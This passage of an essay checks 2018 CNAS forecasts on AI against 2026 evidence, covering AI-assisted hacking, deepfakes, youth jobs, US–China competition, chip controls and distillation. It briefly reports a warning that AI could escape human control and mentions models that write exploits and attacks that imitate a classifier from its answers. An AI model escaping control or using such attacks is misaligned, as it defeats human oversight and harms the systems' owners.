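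These results measure what a model can do, but the forecast was about unskilled people using one. A direct test would have beginners attack the same target with and without the model and compare how far they got. The indirect evidence is mixed. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that results may depend on how well people direct the models and check their output. If so, skilled attackers could gain the most.

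A month after the release, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that early fears of a surge in hacking looked exaggerated. This is weak evidence against the forecast because Anthropic had kept the model from the general public. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads their warning as an admission that nobody can now keep these abilities from malicious users. The forecast was probably right that AI would worsen cyberattacks, but it was wrong to expect narrow AI to be the cause, because the models that now write exploits are general-purpose.

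### Forged audio and video

According to the applications report, published in July 2018, convincing forgeries would also help hackers by extending phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone the victim trusts, from email to phone and video calls. The report said that forged audio and video still seemed noticeably wrong even to untrained people, but would probably fool them in less than five years. Three weeks earlier, the primer had described deepfakes as already "indistinguishable to humans from the real thing". The two statements are hard to reconcile, since both cover audio and video.

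Checking the forecast would take a controlled test in which untrained people try to tell real clips from forged ones. The forecast would be right if they did no better than guessing. News of successful frauds is much weaker evidence and can't settle whether forgers met the July 2023 deadline, because victims usually have no reason to suspect a forgery and failed attempts attract less attention.

The report's larger concern was that recordings would stop serving as proof. Richard Nixon kept enough Senate support to stay in office through two years of investigative reporting on Watergate, and lost it only when the White House tapes came out. If convincing forgeries had been common, his supporters could have dismissed the tapes as fakes. Even imperfect forgeries could have this effect, as long as people believed that a recording might be forged. The authors hoped that technology for certifying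 a recording's origin would help, but doubted that it would be ready in time or overcome people's habit of believing what they see.

### Young workers

The applications report quotes estimates of job displacement that range from 25 million by 2027 to 800 million by 2030, and doesn't choose among them. The authors also made their own calculation by age, combining McKinsey's estimates of how much of the work in each sector machines could do with official data on the ages of each sector's workers. By this calculation, the youngest workers were the most exposed to automation, especially those aged 16–19 and 20–24, whom they expected to be doing routine tasks and to have less education. The authors saw a "silver lining" in that young people have the most time to get an education and adapt, but also a risk that automation would remove the entry-level jobs that help students pay for college.

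The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is thus 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

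Young workers seem to be affected as the report predicted, but for a different reason. The report calculated that they were vulnerable because of the sectors they work in, whereas the Stanford data show young and experienced workers faring differently in similarly exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, more easily than tacit knowledge, which comes from experience. Their research summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports that employment has fallen for young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and risen for experienced workers in those that rely on tacit knowledge.

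If they are right, formal education offers much less protection from automation than it seemed to, because it mainly provides codified knowledge. Someone who was 16 when the report came out and stayed in education to be safe from automation would have been 24 in 2026, and so in the affected group.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures don't establish that AI caused the pattern they describe. Some of the divergence between occupations began before generative AI, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. The gap also shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. That could mean something else has hurt the market for educated beginners, or that AI is hurting it by replacing what they learned.

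Evidence from Canada is less favorable to the forecast. Statistics Canada found little sign that AI had caused the drop in youth hiring there, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Another study by the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown through 2025 regardless of how exposed jobs were to AI. The Bank of Canada found that workers in highly exposed occupations had become more likely to be unemployed, mainly because they had trouble getting hired. This resembles the Stanford result, but the Bank dates the increase from 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

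In *The Weakest Link*, a report for the Centre for the Study of Living Standards, Royer and Tapp (2026) find that the weakness in Canada is concentrated among teenagers. By mid-2026 more than 20 percent of 15- to 19-year-olds in the labor force were unemployed. Teenagers were among those the applications report expected automation to hurt most, but Royer and Tapp attribute part of the deterioration to a slowing economy, which can hurt the youngest workers even without AI.

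## Competition with China and the sources of national power

The primer mentions China in only one sentence, as a major player in AI with a national plan to lead the world by 2030. The group makes its argument about rivalry between states in the competition report.

"Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know" compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine rather than to any particular weapon. Electricity improved nearly every military technology, sometimes dramatically, as with radio and radar, and sometimes only a little, as when electrical detonators replaced burning fuses. According to the primer, a technology this general rarely gives its inventor a lasting advantage, because others can copy it. More depends on how governments and companies use the technology than on who invents it.

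The primer's best example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy, which already led the world in battleships, invented the carrier but at first saw it as a way to launch spotter planes for those battleships. The United States and Japan realized that a carrier could be a floating airfield.

"Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know" acknowledges that nobody knows yet whether inventing AI or using it well will matter more, but suggests that history favors use. Its historical examples are more mixed. Britain's early start in the First Industrial Revolution gave it a lead that other countries took decades to close, and stealth gave the United States an advantage for a generation. The primer treats stealth as a rare case of a technology that others couldn't copy. Britain's lead is harder to treat as an exception, because steam power, like AI, was a general-purpose technology.

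The primer suggests six possible sources of national power in an age of AI. The first is data of the right kind, since phone records are useless for training a system to recognize objects in satellite images. The second is talent, which was so scarce that new PhDs could often command $300,000 to $500,000 a year. The third is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Companies and agencies also have to reorganize to adopt AI, and governments have to cooperate with the private companies that lead the field. According to the primer, China had a significant edge in such cooperation. Finally, a country has to be willing to act, because rules that protect the privacy of health data, for instance, may limit useful applications.

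The primer also describes AI as a bit of both hardware and software, which matters because software usually spreads faster. Training takes a lot of specialized hardware, but the resulting software may need far less computing power to run. Researchers were also publishing their methods and putting trained systems online for free, so a country that couldn't afford to train a leading system might catch up by copying one. How quickly it could do so would depend on whether the makers were willing to share and on what the system was for. Companies everywhere wanted image recognition, so it would spread fast, while software for managing battles would be easier to keep from rivals.

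### Data or computing power

Scharre and Horowitz write in the primer that data fuels machine learning as coal fuels steam engines. The competition report puts data first in its list of six and includes a recommendation on regulating data but none on compute. The primer's own example of AlphaGo Zero suggested a different order, because the program learned without human games. A developer with enough chips could therefore make its own data, at least for Go.

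American policy has since concentrated on chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how people in US policy circles came to believe, after ChatGPT's release, that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain lasting dominance. The Biden administration tried to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. CNAS's emphasis changed too. In a report on global compute, CNAS (2025) expected that, on current trends, American leadership in AI would depend heavily on having enough compute.

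US firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 percent, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) by Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official. Companies need compute to serve customers as well as to train models, so AI can still be expensive after it has been trained. A single answer costs little, but a popular service must produce an enormous number. The Chinese company Moonshot AI gives away the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, but charges $10 per million tokens, or fragments of words, for output when it runs the model itself. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

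It is less clear how much the chip controls have achieved. The Trump administration relaxed them in December 2025 by allowing approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, then the company's second most powerful AI chip. In November 2026 it tightened them again with a rule on remote access, through which Chinese companies can use chips they don't possess. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the controls were getting stricter. The controls didn't stop China from narrowing the gap, but it might have done so faster without them.

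### Two leaders, many users

The competition report said that rivalry in AI could be more intense than the space race because it would be "much more multipolar" and would involve companies as well as states. Although the investor Kai-Fu Lee was predicting a duopoly of the United States and China, the report predicted opportunities for a range of other countries. Israel and Singapore seemed especially likely to benefit, since AI replaces labor with capital and both had more capital than people.

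Lee's prediction describes the present better. Späth finds in *The Great AI Game* (2026) that no state other than the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to everything AI requires, including chips, energy and talent, however much it spends. The competition report's own figures suggested the same. Indian start-ups raised less than $100 million between 2014 and 2017, and investment in Russia was an estimated $12.5 million, while the United States and China were investing billions.

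Many governments did want to compete. By July 2019 at least two dozen had published national AI plans, according to Scharre's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They have mostly gained the use of other countries' models. Späth describes a "rubber-band dynamic", in which freely available models catch up with the leaders within months, so that a country can have AI good enough for its strategic needs without building its own. This roughly matches the primer's expectation of how trained systems would spread, but it leaves these countries dependent on whoever releases the models.

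The CNAS primer was right about companies. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* quotes OpenAI researchers who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country.

### How far behind is China?

The competition report forecast that China would probably stay at the forefront of AI, but expressed uncertainty about whether it would achieve its larger ambitions. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) offers a way to check. It takes the score of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and finds when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo,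 was 177 days behind.

The gap for Kimi was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, because no better open-weight model has come out. If launch is instead dated to 23 October, when customers could already use the model through Moonshot's service, the gap at launch would be about 52 days.

Other measurements show a longer lag. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so Raschka's figure may be too low. American companies may also have reached Kimi's score earlier with models they hadn't released. Even a ten-month gap would leave China ahead of every country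 except the United States.

The authors also worried that the United States would have its "Sputnik moment" only after China had gained a decisive edge. (They date the first Soviet crewed spaceflight to 1958, but it took place in 1961.) Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, used the phrase in January 2025 about a model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek (Liu and Widder, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, 2026). By Raschka's measure that model, DeepSeek-R1, was 130 days behind, so the United States still led when Schumer raised the alarm.

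American officials attribute much of China's progress to distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents that describe the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train an Alibaba model. The right kind of data is still valuable, but some of the best now comes from a competitor's model.

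In the primer, Scharre and Horowitz had described using a similar technique to attack an image classifier, by training an imitation on the classifier's answers. They didn't consider that a rival might want the imitation for its own sake.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to narrowing the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Neither side offered a measurement. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, takes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, because it improved on its predecessor, Kimi K3, after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its original design.

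This is weak evidence, since Moonshot could have collected answers before the defenses improved, and a company can use both a new design and a rival's answers. If Chinese developers were learning from each new American model, one would expect a steady lag of a few months, but a chip shortage could also produce it. To separate the explanations, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the American answers and compare the results.

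### Rivalry and safety

Scharre and Horowitz end the primer by warning about countries racing to deploy AI systems that are prone to accidents or easy to subvert. In the competition report, they and their co-authors call this a "race to the bottom", in which countries set safety aside to be first.

Some later events fit the claim that rivalry weakens safety measures. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, note that President Trump, soon after taking office, rescinded a Biden order that required AI companies to report on safety. Six months later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for removing barriers to innovation and had "Winning the Race" in its title. With that title, officials justified lighter rules by pointing to the rivalry, but they might have dropped the rules even without a rival, because new presidents often reverse their predecessors' orders.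 The cuts in Pentagon testing might also have happened without a rival.

Fear of a rival can keep people developing AI even when they also fear the technology. Dario Amodei, whose earlier paper supplied the primer's example of the cleaning robot, now heads Anthropic. In a 2026 essay he warned that AI could escape human control, and also that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies that Amodei never shows how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, but agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

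In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the US and China. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

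None of this yet requires either country to slow down or test its systems more carefully. The incident channel could still be useful, because the main fear in the primer was that a race would cause more accidents, and a warning from the other country may limit the damage from an accident.

### Is it a race?

Kahl objects that the word "race" implies one finish line and one winner. The United States and China compete over models, computing infrastructure, technical standards and the use of AI in factories, robots and weapons, and leading in one doesn't guarantee leading in the others. He thinks the most likely result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American firms would sell the most advanced services, while Chinese companies would spread cheaper and slightly weaker technology around the world and do better at putting AI into machines. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than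 You Think*, Kahl and Jim Mitre count at least five races, including those to bring AI into the economy and into national security organizations.

The competition report says the United States may be in "a new space race", the kind of language Kahl dislikes. But its argument is close to his, since it also predicts that the outcome will depend on adoption.

Späth agrees that other countries aren't in the same contest, but he defends the term for the United States and China, for which he calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post." The best reason to agree with him is the theory behind the chip controls, which holds that AI could suddenly improve so fast that a small lead becomes permanent. Asia Society answers that no single threshold would make a country all-powerful, and that competitors would copy whatever the leader built, as the Soviet Union did when it ended the American nuclear monopoly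 after four years.

Raschka's figures show Chinese models getting closer to American ones. The lag at release was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This suggests the American lead isn't compounding yet, since the lag should then be growing. But these are only three models, and a runaway lead would appear first in systems that companies hadn't released.

Scharre now doubts that the United States will have a technological advantage in war at all. In *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), he writes that US dominance "is waning", and that the country won't have the kind of lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision-guided weapons. He points out that Iran, a far weaker country, launched more than 4,400 drones and destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft. This is better evidence about cheap drones than about AI, in which the US military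 was probably well ahead of Iran's, but it supports the view that leading in a technology doesn't ensure success. Scharre thinks the United States can remain the strongest military power if it adapts now, much as he and his co-authors argued in 2018.

### What became of four recommendations

The competition report ends with eleven recommendations to the US government. Later policy matches some of them, but this is little evidence that the report influenced policy, because others were already asking for similar things.

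*Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know* recommended a national AI strategy. By the time it was published, the Trump administration had held an AI summit, and Representative Elise Stefanik had introduced a bill to create a national commission. Trump then announced an American AI Initiative in an executive order, which the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* treats as one of the foundations for a strategy. But in the Atlantic Council's *A Candle in the Dark* (2019), a former defense secretary wrote that a coherent strategy "has yet to materialize". The AI Action Plan came in July 2025, seven years after the primer's recommendation.

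The competition report also repeats the primer's call for more federal investment in AI safety. Safety research is now a substantial field, but much of the best-known work comes from AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The primer called specifically for public money for reliable and explainable systems in national security. Only budget figures that separate safety from other AI research could show whether the government provided that money. The Pentagon's cuts to its testing staff go against the spirit of the primer's advice on red teams.

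Export limits have gone furthest. The primer called for restrictions on "sensitive technologies" without mentioning chips, and Transformer traces the chip controls to later fears about artificial general intelligence. Protecting intellectual property from theft, which the primer also called for, has proved harder. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, according to AsiaOne, US officials warned that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments.

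Lastly, the primer urged the United States to lead in developing international norms for the safe use of AI in national security. In 2023 the State Department issued a nonbinding declaration on responsible military use of AI, which dozens of countries have endorsed. Horowitz was at the Pentagon by then and may have influenced it, but that wouldn't make the declaration a result of the 2018 report. The primer had proposed working with "like-minded allies", whereas the 2026 talks were with China. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement.
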